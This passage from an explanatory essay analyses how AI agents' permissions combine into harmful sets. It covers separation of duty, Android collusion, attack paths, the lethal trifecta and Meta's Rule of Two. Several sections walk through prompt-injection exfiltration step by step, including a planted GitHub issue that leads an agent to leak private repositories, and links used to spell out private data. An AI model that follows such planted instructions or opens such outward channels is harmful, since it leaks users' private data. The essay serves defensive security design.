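Adding a permission never shrinks the closure, because every rule that fired before still fires. Any subset of a safe set is therefore safe. A set of permissions is unsafe exactly when it contains a minimal harmful set, so the minimal harmful sets form the boundary between safe and unsafe. The clerk moves this boundary, so that seven of the assistant's 16 possible sets of permissions are now unsafe, up from five.

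The same test works for a group of agents. The group is unsafe exactly when its combined permissions contain a minimal harmful set. Suppose a research agent has only *w* and a payroll agent has only *s*. The research agent opens a web page with a planted instruction to ask the payroll agent for the salary table. The payroll agent supplies it, and the research agent requests a web address with the salary figures written into it. Each agent would pass a separate review, even though their combined permissions, {*w*, *s*}, are a minimal harmful set.

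The theorem assumes that the agents can pass instructions and data to one another. This is a sensible default, since *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) compared four popular multi-agent frameworks and found that three include no confinement and the fourth only partial confinement. If a company keeps its agents apart, the analyst can add a condition, *c*, that the two agents can exchange data. The minimal harmful set is then {*w*, *s*, *c*}, and cutting the connection becomes another way to block the leak.

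### Which of the further claims hold?

A program can quickly check whether a given set is a minimal harmful set. It computes the closure of the set to confirm that the set is harmful, then leaves out each member in turn and computes the closure again to confirm that the rest is safe. A set of ten permissions needs eleven closures. Spera also states that this problem is coNP-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems whose "no" answers have short, easily checked proofs. Given the fast method, that can be true only if P = NP, which few computer scientists believe. Spera's proof assumes that recognising a minimal hitting set is coNP-complete, but a program can do that just as quickly, also by leaving out one member at a time. The later Datalog paper repeats the claim about minimal harmful sets.

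The difficulty lies in listing all the minimal harmful sets, because there can be millions, or in finding the smallest. Finding one is easy. Take all four of the assistant's permissions and try to remove each in turn, restoring it if the remainder becomes safe:

- Without *m*, the set {*w*, *s*, *e*} is still harmful, so *m* stays out.
- Without *w*, the set {*s*, *e*} is safe, so *w* goes back.
- Without *s*, the set {*w*, *e*} is safe, so *s* goes back.
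- Without *e*, the set {*w*, *s*} is still harmful, so *e* stays out.

This leaves {*w*, *s*}. Trying *w* first and then *s* would have led to {*m*, *e*}. Spera proposes computing the full list in advance and checking each new group of agents against it, but computing the closure of the group's pool once gives the same result without the list. A designer needs the list only to decide what to remove.

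Spera also presents a theorem that the size of the closure is submodular, meaning that the permissions an agent already has never increase what a new one adds. The three-point example contradicts this. The closures of {*u*₁}, {*u*₂} and {*u*₁, *u*₂} have sizes 1, 1 and 3, so *u*₂ adds one point to an agent with no permissions but two points to an agent that has *u*₁. If the theorem were true, a permission that is harmless alone could not become dangerous in combination with others, and non-compositionality could not occur.

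The error also undermines a guarantee about choosing permissions greedily, which means repeatedly adding whichever one makes the most new points reachable. According to Spera, the greedy method reaches at least 1 − 1/*e* of the best possible total, or about 63 percent (here *e* is the mathematical constant, not the mail permission). Suppose a designer can add two permissions. Permissions *a* and *b* each lead to one further point, while *u*₁ and *u*₂ lead to no further points separately but to 100 together. The greedy method picks *a* and *b* and reaches 4 points, counting the permissions themselves, when *u*₁ and *u*₂ would have reached 102. A tester who adds permissions one at a time and watches for large jumps could also be misled, since *u*₁ and *u*₂ each look less important than *a* or *b*.

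The lemma behind Spera's "safe audit surface", a map of what an agent could safely acquire, contains a smaller error. According to the lemma, any permission the agent can safely add must be the last missing input of some rule. In the three-point example, an agent with no permissions can safely add *u*₁, but the only rule is missing both its inputs. The proof that the map is complete depends on this lemma, so it fails too. The closure algorithm, the three-point proof, the boundary and the test for groups of agents do not depend on any of these claims.

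Spera found that 42.6 percent of 900 recorded tool tasks from two public benchmarks contained a joint dependency, meaning a step that needed several earlier results at once. The rate was 47.4 percent in ToolBench and 36.5 percent in TaskBench. These were ordinary tasks, so the figure does not measure how often tools combine to cause harm. It does suggest that rules with several inputs are common enough that analyzing permissions one at a time would misrepresent many real tasks. An automatic rule identified the dependencies in ToolBench, and Spera had not yet completed a planned check against two further benchmarks.

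### When agents can create new permissions

The closure calculation always ends because the list of points is fixed. But real agents create files, scripts, accounts and other agents, and grant rights to them. New points can then keep appearing, and a program that runs until there are no more may never stop. *DelegateGuard* (2026) studies agents that issue permissions to sub-agents. It treats granting a sub-agent a permission that the agent itself lacks as a failure "even before the child acts".

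Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, asked whether a cleverer program could always settle the matter. Their model is a table with a row for each subject (a user or running program) and a column for each object (anything a subject might have rights to, including other subjects). Each cell lists the subject's rights to the object. A fixed set of commands changes the table. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then carries out a series of operations that add or delete rights or create or destroy subjects or objects.

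In one of their examples, the table starts with two subjects, Sam and Joe, who have no rights. Sam creates two files, Code and Data, which makes him their owner. He then gives Joe the right to execute Code and the right to read Data. These four commands add two columns and four rights to the table. The safety question is whether any sequence of commands could put a given right into a cell that lacked it. An analyst first removes the subjects that the company trusts, because an owner can always grant others rights to a file, which would make the answer trivially yes.

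Harrison and colleagues proved that the question is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer it correctly for every set of commands and every starting table. Their proof shows that the table can simulate any computer. A Turing machine is a simplified computer with a tape divided into cells, each containing a symbol, and a head that reads one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of a fixed number of states. At each step, its state and the symbol under the head determine what the head writes, which way it moves and which state comes next.

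The table represents each cell of the tape as a subject. Each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order. A symbol in a cell becomes a right that the subject has to itself, and the machine's state becomes an extra right at the cell under the head. Suppose the machine is in state *q*, reads X, and should write Y, move left and enter state *p*. The matching command checks that one subject has the rights *q* and X to itself and that the subject to its left owns it. It then replaces X with Y, deletes *q* and gives the owner the right *p* to itself. If the head moves past the last cell, another command creates a new subject. At most one command can apply at any time, so the changes to the table match the machine's steps.

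The right that stands for the machine's final state appears in the table only if the machine reaches that state. Computer scientists already knew that no program can predict this for every Turing machine. A program that always answered the safety question could make this prediction, so no such program exists. Even for some fixed sets of commands, no program can answer the safety question for every starting table.

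It may still be possible to prove a particular system safe. Harrison and colleagues compare the result with one about programming languages. No program can determine, for every possible grammar, whether it is ambiguous, yet people can write a grammar for a language such as Algol and prove it unambiguous. Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, says the theorem shows that it is "depressingly easy" to design rules for which the calculation is impossible, and complains that readers often take it to mean that the calculation is never possible.

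Whether it is possible depends mainly on what the commands can do:

| Commands can | Answering the safety question |
|---|---|
| Create and delete | Impossible in general |
| Create but not delete | Impossible in general |
| Delete but not create | Always possible, but can be extremely slow |
| Neither | Fast for a fixed set of commands |

The second row comes from later work, summarised in Purdue University's lecture slides *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*. Harrison and colleagues proved the third. Without creation, only finitely many tables are possible, but the problem is as hard as any that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Deletion makes it slow because using one right may mean losing another, so the order of commands matters. With neither creation nor deletion, rights can only be added to the table, so the closure calculation works.

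The question is also decidable if every command carries out just one operation. That restriction is unrealistic, because a user could not create a file and become its owner in one command. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li found an error in the 1976 analysis of this case, which textbooks had reproduced. The original proof ignored deletions because it assumed they can never help a right spread. But the definition counts a leak whenever a right enters a cell that lacked it immediately before, so deleting a right and putting it back is a leak. Tripunitara and Li repaired the proof and reached the same conclusion. They also showed that safety in general remains undecidable under a more natural definition, which asks whether a right can appear where it was absent at the start.

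### Creation under restricted rules

In the take-grant model, the safety question can be answered in time proportional to the size of the system, even though subjects can create as many objects as they like. According to *Foundational Results*, a chapter of a security textbook, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented such a system in 1976, the same year as the undecidability theorem.

The model is a graph whose arrows carry rights. It has four rules:

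- Take: if A has the "take" right over B, A can copy any right that B has.
- Grant: if A has the "grant" right over B, A can give B a copy of any right that A has.
- Create: A can make a new object and have any rights over it.
- Remove: A can give up its own rights over an object.

These rules let rights travel in unexpected directions. Suppose the payroll clerk can take rights from the assistant, but the assistant has no rights over the clerk. The clerk's right to read salaries can still reach the assistant. The assistant creates a folder and gives itself take and grant rights over it. The clerk takes the grant right over the folder from the assistant and uses it to put the right to read salaries into the folder. The assistant then takes that right out. If every party is able to act, a right can reach anyone connected to its holder by a chain of take and grant arrows, whichever way the arrows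 point. A program can therefore check whether a right can reach someone by looking for such a chain, without trying out sequences of commands.

The clerk in this example has to cooperate. The analysis shows what the parties could do together, and a confused deputy may cooperate without intending to.

*DelegateGuard* offers agent designers an even simpler restriction, which requires authority only to shrink as one agent delegates to another. If every sub-agent receives a subset of its creator's permissions, the group's pool stays the same however many sub-agents there are, and one closure covers them all. Newly created files and accounts still need their own rules, because a script that an agent writes and then runs may do something none of its listed tools can.

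Object-capability systems also restrict how access can spread. Miller lists the four ways a program can get a token for an object: it had the token at the start, it created the object, its creator gave it the token, or another program with access to both it and the object passed it the token.

A limit on authority based on these connections alone is often too broad to be useful, as it was for the office assistant. Miller gets a narrower limit by also considering how some of the programs behave. If the payroll clerk were a simple program that told employees only their own salary, the assistant would still be connected to the salary files, but an analyst could tell from the program's code that the full table cannot get out that way. With a human clerk or another language model, the analyst has no such code to rely on and has to keep the broader limit.

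### Tokens that are worth more together

Some object-capability systems deliberately let two tokens together give access that neither gives alone, which is called rights amplification. C2 Wiki's *Rights Amplification* illustrates it with a sealer and an unsealer, a pair of objects in Miller's programming language E. The sealer puts a message or a token in a closed box, and only the matching unsealer can open it. Terse Systems' *Confining Capabilities* compares the pair to a canner and a can opener. A program needs both the box and the unsealer to use what is inside, though it can pass the box on without the unsealer.

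Suppose the box contains a token for the salary files, one agent has the box, and another has the unsealer. In Spera's notation, the rule is {box, unsealer} → *s*, which has the same form as the three-point example. An inventory of who can open the salary files would list neither agent. An encrypted backup and its password are related in the same way, and a company could easily leave them with two different agents.

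C2 Wiki also describes a version with signed certificates. One certifies that anyone who needs to know about Foo also needs to know about Bar, and another certifies that John needs to know about Foo. Together they give John access to Bar, though neither mentions both John and Bar. An analyst therefore has to include both the certificates and the rules for interpreting them.

The mechanism has good uses, such as requiring a quorum for an action. But like Saltzer and Schroeder's lock with two keys, it adds no protection once one agent holds both keys. Miller later agreed, in the forum thread *"Rights Amplification" term alternate?*, that "authority amplification" would have been a better name. *DelegateGuard* uses that phrase differently, to mean an agent issuing a permission it does not have.

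### Permissions spread over a company's agents

A large company may have hundreds of agents, and pooling all their permissions would almost certainly produce a harmful set. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, tries to identify which agents' permissions can actually combine. One agent can influence another if it can write to something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. Parisel treats every message channel as two-way because even a one-way delegation gets a reply, which can contain a planted instruction. An agent's effective autonomy combines what it can do itself with what can be done by every agent it can influence, directly or through other agents.

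The model ignores links that seem minor, meaning those whose distance is below a threshold set by the company. To measure distance, it arranges the company's resources in a tree of divisions and departments. Two resources that share only the top of the tree have a distance of 1/2. Each further level they share divides the distance by four, and sensitive data can raise it by a factor of up to two. For a link through a shared resource, Parisel uses the greatest distance between anything the first agent can write and anything the second can read. For a message channel, the calculation includes all the actions of both agents.

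Parisel then looks for three dangerous patterns:

- An agent can approve access for another agent and also influence it.
- An agent can influence the agent that approves its access.
- An agent's influence brings together two areas that company policy keeps apart, such as finance and production systems.

In a worked example with ten agents, one agent requests a file and writes the evidence that a second agent reads before approving the release, so the requester can influence the decision about its own access. Each agent passes the individual check because its reach is about 0.22, even counting what it can do through others, and the company's limit for a single agent is 0.5. The pair fails because it fits the second pattern. Another pair fails because one agent both influences the other and can authorise the other's access to a software release file.

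The threshold is a weakness. In the example it is 0.21875, and the links in both failing pairs have exactly that value. Raising the threshold to 0.22 would remove both links and both warnings, although no agent's permissions would change. The measure also reflects distance within the company, not the severity of an action, so the distance between reading a file and deleting it is zero. Two agents in the payroll department could form a harmful combination and still fall below the threshold because they work with neighbouring resources. A company that wants a cautious answer should set the threshold to zero, which keeps every link. Parisel presents the method as a way to find arrangements that deserve review, and has not tested it on a real company.

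Effective autonomy also misses some combinations because it follows influence in only one direction. Suppose one agent reads outside mail (*m*), another reads the salary files (*s*), and both write to a folder used by a third agent, which sends mail (*e*). The mail reader's effective autonomy is {*m*, *e*}, the salary reader's is {*s*, *e*} and the sender's is {*e*}. Even without the clerk's route, the planted instruction and the salary table can both reach the folder, and the sender can then mail the table out. None of the three sets contains {*m*, *s*, *e*}, but the three agents' pooled permissions do. Parisel's method also groups agents connected by any chain of links, regardless of direction. An analyst looking for minimal harmful sets should pool the permissions of each group.

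## What happened when earlier systems forbade combinations of permissions?

Firms separated the job of ordering goods from the job of paying for them long before they had computers, because an employee who does both can easily steal. Designers of access-control software later copied the practice, and in 2009 three researchers applied it to phone apps. Administrators of company networks now search for ordinary permissions that add up to full control. Each of these methods can stop the combinations it checks for. Most of the failures came from checking too small a unit, such as a single person, login session or app, when several together caused the harm.

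### Separation of duty

Separation of duty means splitting a sensitive task so that nobody can complete it alone. Clark and Wilson made it one of their two main defences against fraud and error in an influential 1987 paper on commercial security. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, work through Clark and Wilson's example of a company that buys goods in four steps:

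- place the order
- record the invoice and check it against the order
- confirm that the goods have arrived and match the invoice
- authorise the payment

An employee with all four permissions could order goods that never arrive and pay an accomplice for them. The company's computer cannot detect whether the goods are in the warehouse, so its records depend on what employees enter. Clark and Wilson wanted different people to carry out the steps, so that a false record would require several of them to lie.

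In Li and colleagues' version, completing all four steps must take at least three people, and nobody may both place orders and authorise payments. Suppose Alice can confirm deliveries and authorise payments, while Bob can place orders and record invoices. Neither can both place orders and authorise payments, but together they hold all four permissions, so two people can complete a purchase that should require three.

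Companies usually attach permissions to roles, such as Warehouse or Finance, and separate duties by making certain roles mutually exclusive. In the example, nobody may hold more than one of the Warehouse, Accounting and Finance roles, and nobody in Finance may also belong to Engineering or Quality, which can place orders. It then takes three different people to confirm the delivery, record the invoice and authorise the payment. Evolveum's *Segregation of Duties* describes role exclusion as the basic mechanism in midPoint, a program for managing staff accounts. The program can refuse a forbidden pair or ask for extra approval.

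Software can check exclusions quickly by looking at one person at a time. Checking the actual requirement is harder because it concerns groups. If a purchase must involve at least three people, a program has to check every pair of employees, and a staff of 1,000 has 499,500 pairs. If it must involve at least four, the program has to check about 166 million groups of three. Li and colleagues prove that the general problem is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large case.

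Anyone who relies on exclusions still has to show that they are sufficient. Li and colleagues prove that this problem is also coNP-complete, even if each exclusion names only two roles and the only requirement is that nobody can do the whole task alone. They add that general-purpose solvers work well on such problems in practice. Exclusions that were sufficient can also become insufficient when a role gains a permission, even if nobody breaks an exclusion. If the company later lets Finance record invoices, two people can again complete the whole task. One person in Finance can record an invoice and pay it, while a colleague in both Warehouse and Engineering places the order and confirms the delivery.

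Tan, Davies and colleagues (2025) found a similar difficulty in next-generation access control, a newer model in which permissions depend on the attributes of users and files. Their algorithm for deciding whether a system is safe performs much better than trying every possibility, but real examples of mutually exclusive attributes pushed it close to its worst case.

A check of current permissions can also miss a fraud carried out in stages. In another of Li and colleagues' examples, Bob places an order, loses the permission to order, and then receives the permission to authorise payments. He never holds both permissions at once, but he can authorise payment for his own order. The company can prevent this by cancelling unfinished purchases whenever it takes a permission away, or by keeping a history of each purchase and stopping anyone who has done one step from doing a conflicting one.

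An AI assistant could exploit the same gap. On Monday, when it has *s* (read the salary files), it could save the salary table in a shared folder. On Tuesday, when it has *e* (send mail) instead, it could mail the saved copy. A check that counts every permission the assistant has ever held would catch this.

Rules that apply only within a single login session leave a similar gap. The American standard for role-based access control has a rule that stops a user from activating two mutually exclusive roles in the same session. Li and colleagues point out that the user can log out, log in again with the other role and complete the task. A limit on what an agent can use in one conversation has the same weakness if the agent keeps notes or files between conversations.

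Even a perfect check doesn't prevent collusion. If a fraud needs three people, three dishonest employees can still commit it, so the company is relying on how hard it is to recruit all three. Two agents that run the same model may offer much less protection than two clerks, because a single planted message could steer both.

### Kirin's rules for phone apps

Researchers tested forbidden combinations of permissions on a large collection of real phone apps. In 2009, each Android app came with a list of the permissions it requested, and users had to accept the whole list or not install the app. *On Lightweight Mobile Phone Application Certification* (Enck, Ongtang and McDaniel, 2009) presented Kirin, a tool that checked the list against nine rules before installation and rejected any app that broke one. One rule forbade apps from having permission to monitor outgoing calls, record audio and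 use the internet together. An app with all three permissions could detect a call, record it and upload the recording.

The researchers ran the rules on 311 of the most popular apps in the official Android store, and ten broke at least one. They judged that five of these did something dangerous enough to call for extreme caution, and that the other five had reasonable uses for their permissions. About 97 percent of the apps passed, so the rules would have inconvenienced few people. But the researchers tested popular apps, not known malware, so their results cannot show what share of malicious apps the rules would have caught.

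Forbidding combinations of permissions may block more legitimate work for agents than it did for phone apps. Few of the phone apps needed a forbidden combination to do their work, but the office assistant needs one to answer questions about pay.

Kirin also accepted any app that its rules did not forbid. Saltzer and Schroeder had warned against this kind of design in 1975, advising designers to refuse access by default and list what they allow. When a list of permitted things is wrong, it usually blocks something legitimate and somebody soon complains, but a mistake in a list of forbidden things lets something through, which "may go unnoticed in normal use". Any defence that only lists harmful combinations has the same weakness.

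### Splitting a combination between apps

Schlegel, Zhang and colleagues (2011) built *Soundcomber*, an experimental app that could steal credit-card numbers from phone calls without holding a forbidden combination of permissions. It had permission to use the microphone, as a voice-memo app would, but not to intercept outgoing calls or use the internet. It worked out which company the user had called by recognising the recorded greeting, then picked the card number out of the recording of the call. It then had only 16 digits to send, which it could pass to another app with internet access or write into a web address for the phone's browser to open.

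Soundcomber worked without two of the three permissions in Kirin's rule, those for monitoring calls and using the internet. It replaced the permission to monitor calls with speech recognition, a skill that is not on any list of permissions. An app with only the microphone and internet permissions could therefore have done the same harm and passed the rule, so the rule's combination was not minimal. Soundcomber still needed an internet connection, but another app on the phone could supply it, so a check of Soundcomber's own permissions would find nothing wrong.

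The other app need not be malicious. In *Permission Re-Delegation*, Felt, Wang and colleagues (2011) studied apps that use their own permissions on behalf of others, as Hardy's compiler did. Of 872 Android apps, 320 (37 percent) were at risk because they had permissions and accepted requests from other apps without requiring those apps to have any. Felt and colleagues looked more closely at the 16 apps that came with the phone's operating system and built working attacks on five of them. For example, any app could make the Settings app turn Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or location tracking on or off, even without permission to do so itself. They probably missed some attacks because their program for tracing paths through the apps' code could not follow every kind of call. They note that Kirin's rules do not cover interaction between apps.

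Developers can also write apps to cooperate. In *Analysis of the Communication between Colluding Applications on Modern Smartphones* (2012), Marforio, Ritzdorf and colleagues argue that approving each app separately leads users to believe they have limited the damage that app can do. They built several open and hidden channels between apps and tested two popular research tools for detecting such channels or tracking data. The tools found only some of the channels.

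The hidden channels in Schlegel and colleagues' work included the phone's vibration and volume settings, which one app can change and another can read. Saltzer and Schroeder had already advised designers to share as little as possible between users, because anything shared could carry information between them.

Collusion has also occurred outside the laboratory. *Wild Android collusions* (2016) describes a large group of apps that colluded for a long time before anyone noticed. They all used a malicious version of the MoPlus software kit, so a developer could have added the collusion to an app unintentionally.

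When an app acts on another app's request, Felt and colleagues' repair limits it to the permissions both apps have. In their tests, this blocked every attack they had found. However, it can make apps need more permissions. Beer Cloud, an app that finds bars serving a particular beer, used a separate scanner app to read barcodes, so under the repair it would have needed its own permission to use the camera. In a random sample of 20 apps, 11 either offered services to other apps or used other apps' services, and their developers might have had to make small changes.

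The repair does not stop an app from passing on data it obtained earlier for its own purposes. It would stop the payroll agent from opening the salary files at the research agent's request, because the research agent lacks *s*. But the payroll agent could still reply with figures it had already read. The research agent would keep its web access and could send the figures out, because receiving a reply does not reduce an agent's permissions.

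*Towards Taming Privilege-Escalation Attacks on Android* (2012) proposes a broader fix that checks the whole chain of requests between apps and controls their use of files and local network connections. The evaluation used known attacks, so it does not show how the fix would handle a channel nobody had thought of.

Schlegel and colleagues' own defence blanks out the recording when the user calls a number on a protected list, such as a credit-card company's. It does not depend on closing the channels, because a recording without the card number cannot leak it through any of them. The office equivalent would be to ensure that the assistant never receives the salary table, either directly or through the payroll clerk.

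A group of apps is unsafe when its pooled permissions contain a harmful combination. Checking the pooled permissions of every app on a phone would trigger a warning on almost every phone, because one app can record sound and another can use the internet. Checking pairs of apps is more precise, but Felt and colleagues' 872 apps form 379,756 pairs, and a useful check would also have to account for which apps can exchange data.

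### Permissions that lead to stronger permissions

Li and colleagues' analysis assumes that people can't use the permissions they hold to gain others. This is often false in cloud systems, where companies rent computers and storage from a provider. On Amazon's cloud service, a user who starts a virtual machine can assign it a role if they have a separate permission to do so. Programs on that machine then act with the role's permissions.

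Suppose a company using Amazon's cloud lets a junior developer start machines, run programs on them and assign them any role, including the administrator's. The developer can start a machine with the administrator's role and use it to do anything an administrator can, yet wouldn't appear on a list of administrators. This requires both the permission to start machines and the permission to assign roles, because a role needs a machine to receive it and a machine without a role has no special access. The company can prevent this without removing either permission, because Amazon lets it specify which roles each user may assign.

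Company networks contain longer routes of this kind. A support worker may be able to reset an engineer's password, and the engineer's account may control a server where an administrator is logged in. Each arrangement has an ordinary purpose, but someone who takes over the support worker's account may be able to reach the administrator's without exploiting a software flaw.

Attack path management means finding and breaking these routes across a whole network. A program maps users, machines, accounts and groups, with arrows showing who can take control of what. The map includes current login sessions as well as permissions, and the program has to update it continually because both change. Following the arrows from an ordinary account shows everything that account could eventually control, much like the closure calculation. Administrators can then remove out-of-date permissions and shrink groups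 that have too many members, starting where many routes meet.

There is evidence that this helps. *Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) studied attacks in which an intruder uses the accounts logged in to one machine to take over others. In an evaluation on an organisation with several hundred thousand users and machines, its system allowed administrators to reduce by 96 percent the number of machines from which an intruder could launch a large attack of this kind. This is a large improvement, but the changes were not a blocking set, because an intruder who started from one of the remaining machines could still succeed.

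The calculations are easier when each step on the map needs only one starting point. If administrators can also remove each arrow separately, a program can quickly find the fewest arrows that cut an attacker off from a target, even in a large network. (This is called the minimum cut problem.) In the cloud example, the developer needs several permissions at once, so an ordinary map can include this step only if somebody writes a rule that adds an arrow to the administrator's role from every user who has all of those permissions.

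A map drawn from the permission records would show the office assistant's account with access to the mail and the salary files. It would show no arrow from an outsider to the assistant, because the company never gave the outsider any control over it. But anyone who can send the assistant a message may be able to steer it, so the analyst has to add an arrow to the assistant from everyone who can write text that it will read. With permission *m*, that includes anyone who knows its email address.

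## Are private data, untrusted content and an outward channel the right three conditions?

Kirin's rules named particular Android permissions, and Soundcomber got round one of them by using speech recognition in place of a permission. Willison's lethal trifecta, which he described in June 2025, names three kinds of access instead:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
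- an outward channel, meaning any way of communicating externally that could carry the data to the attacker

The three conditions match the three parts of the office assistant's formula, (*m* OR *w*) AND *s* AND (*e* OR *w*). Swapping one tool for another that gives the same kind of access does not get round the rule. The outward channel is the hardest condition to specify. Willison calls the possible channels almost limitless, because an agent can put stolen text into a request to another program, the address of an image or a link for the user to click.

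Willison advises users to remove one of the three conditions rather than rely on filters that try to recognise attacks. Vendors often advertise that their filters catch 95 percent of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security. If each attempt has an independent 5 percent chance of getting through, an attacker has better than even odds after 14 attempts and about a 95 percent chance after 60. In September 2025, *The Economist* suggested that AI developers should copy Victorian engineers, who overbuilt their structures because they could not trust their iron. Willison replied in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* that this approach doesn't suit security, because an attacker will search for the one attack in a hundred that works.

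Filters have improved since then. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that none of 720 attack attempts had succeeded against three of its models in Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. The attempts covered only 72 scenarios, so they are weaker evidence than 720 unrelated attacks would be. Willison wanted more independent confirmation. He doubted that any such mode could stop an agent from running a malicious software package that it fetched by following a project's ordinary-looking test instructions. Later that month, Willison (2026) discussed a case in which the classifier let malware start and then blocked Claude's command to stop it. Claude had not followed a planted instruction in that case. Removing one of the three conditions avoids this problem because it does not depend on recognising the attack.

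### All three conditions in one server

One of the incidents on Willison's list involved GitHub, a site where developers keep code in public or private repositories. Anyone can report a problem with a public repository by filing an "issue". In May 2025, Invariant Labs, in *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), demonstrated an attack on an account that had a public repository for a simple Pac-Man game and several private ones. The researchers connected the account to the Claude Desktop app through GitHub's official MCP server and filed an issue containing a planted instruction. The account's owner then asked Claude to look at the open issues, and the attack went through the three conditions in turn:

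1. Untrusted content: Claude read the planted issue.
2. Private data: Claude followed the instruction and read the private repositories.
3. Outward channel: Claude put what it had found into a pull request, a proposed change to the game's code that anyone could read.

The leaked details included the owner's salary and plans to move to South America. The agent ran on Claude 4 Opus, which was then very new. Every tool was trustworthy and the server's code had no bug, so Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem by patching the server. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but the researchers note that many users choose "Always Allow". EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, had the same structure. According to Matsuoka, it combined an outsider's email, Copilot's access to company content and an outgoing request, and Microsoft reported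 no known use of it against customers.

Invariant Labs proposed limiting the agent to one repository per session. An agent working on the public repository could not open the private ones, and an agent working on a private repository would not see issues filed by strangers, so neither session would meet all three conditions.

GitHub later offered a way to remove the untrusted content. In the "lockdown mode" that GitHub (2025) introduced in December 2025, the server shows the agent only material from people with permission to change the repository's code. This is a serious drawback for a project that wants an agent to sort bug reports from the public, because it hides those reports. The protection also depends on the server identifying people correctly. Docker's *CVE-2026-48529*, a security flaw notice, explains that a server with several users could store the first user's identity and access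 rights and apply them to everyone else. The server could then treat an outsider's text as safe and pass it to the agent, even with lockdown mode on.

### From browsers to agents

The trifecta resembles an older rule for the code of web browsers. Chromium is the open-source project behind Google's Chrome, and its security guidelines have included a "Rule of 2" since 2019, according to Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*. Under the rule, a piece of code may have no more than two of these:

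- untrustworthy inputs
- an unsafe programming language
- high privilege

In an unsafe language such as C++, programming mistakes can corrupt the computer's memory, and an attacker may be able to exploit those mistakes to take control. Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* cites a Microsoft estimate that they account for about 70 percent of the vulnerabilities fixed each year. A developer who wants Chrome to decode images from the internet can write the decoder in a safe language such as Rust, run it in a sandbox with few permissions, or accept only images that provably come from a trusted company.

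Chromium's security team generally refuses new features that have all three properties, but it admits that some existing code has them. On Windows, for example, the C++ code that handles network traffic does not run in a sandbox by default. Chromium developers also write that the rule stops them from releasing some features.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) adapts this idea and credits both Chromium and Willison. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta wants an agent to have no more than two of three properties in a session:

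- Untrusted input: the agent can process material from sources it has no reason to trust.
- Sensitive access: it can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- Power to act: it can communicate externally or change state, for example by editing files or making a purchase.

The analogy with browsers is loose. Chromium's developers can replace C++ with Rust, but agent designers have no equivalent fix, because no available model is certain to ignore planted text. Applied literally, Chromium's rule would make them choose between untrusted input and high privilege. Meta's rule splits privilege into what an agent can reach and what it can do, so an agent that takes untrusted input can still have one of the two. That split makes sense for data theft, which requires both.

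### An email assistant with two of the three

Meta's main example is Email-Bot, an assistant that summarises new mail, searches old mail and sends replies. An instruction planted in a spam message could make it collect private mail and forward it to an attacker. Removing one property at a time gives three designs.

Without untrusted input, Email-Bot processes only messages from trustworthy senders, such as close friends. It ignores most mail from strangers, including mail the user may need. A friend can still forward a hostile message or lose control of an account.

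Without sensitive access, Email-Bot works in a test environment that contains no real mail, which is safe but useless for managing an inbox. An inbox contains both private messages and messages from strangers, so permission to read it gives the bot two of the three properties.

Without the power to act freely, Email-Bot can send mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft. This design keeps the most useful features, but even a trusted recipient can become part of an outward channel. In May 2026, Willison described an attack on Microsoft's Copilot Cowork that used its ability to send messages to the user's own inbox without approval. Those messages could include images from outside websites, and when the user opened a message, the request for the image could carry stolen data to the attacker.

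An agent can also change which two properties it has during a session. For example, when the office assistant compares the company's salaries with figures on an industry website, it can read the website first. The surrounding software then withdraws *w* and *e* before the assistant opens the salary files and shows the employee a comparison. The assistant may have read a planted instruction, but it can no longer send anything out.

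Meta describes this as a one-way switch. If the software restored web access, the assistant would have the planted instruction, the salaries and an outward channel in the same session. Withdrawing access to the website or the salary files instead would not help, because the assistant would keep the text it had already read until a new session started.

Even a new session may not be enough if the agent keeps notes. Commenting on Meta's post *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a security researcher asked whether changing state includes changing the agent's memory. It should, because the agent could save a planted instruction in one session and follow it in a later one with different permissions.

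Some tasks, such as answering an outsider's question about pay, need all three properties at once. Under Meta's rule, an agent with such a task must not work autonomously and needs approval from a person or "another reliable means of validation".

People are not very reliable at supervising agents. Anthropic tested 1,053 paid developers by replacing one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 percent of them refused it. Anthropic found that its auto mode would have blocked 89 percent of those commands. Meta itself warns that users may confirm an action blindly. Supervision can therefore make an attack less likely to succeed, but it does not remove a condition the way withdrawing a permission does.

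### Counting properties, not tools

Meta's rule limits properties, and one tool can have several of them. The office assistant's permissions have these:

| Permission | Untrusted input | Sensitive access | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| *m*: read mail | Yes | Yes | No |
| *w*: fetch web pages | Yes | No | Yes |
| *s*: read salary files | No | Yes | No |
| *e*: send mail | No | Disputed | Yes |

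An assistant with only two tools, *w* and *s*, has all three properties, so an administrator who read "no more than two" as a limit on tools would approve a minimal harmful set. An agent with ten tools that all read the company's own files would have only one of the three properties.

In July 2026, Claude's chat service had a combination like {*w*, *s*}, with memories of the user's past conversations in place of the salary files. Its web tool could read hostile pages and send data out through the addresses it requested. To prevent such leaks, Anthropic let the tool open only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, so the agent could not write private data into an address of its own.

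However, the tool could also follow links on pages it had already opened. Ayush Paul exploited this with a site that had a link for each letter, so that the agent spelled out private information by choosing which links to follow. Willison reports that Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links on the pages it fetched. An attacker who can offer an agent a choice of addresses and see which it picks therefore has an outward channel, even if the agent can't compose addresses itself.

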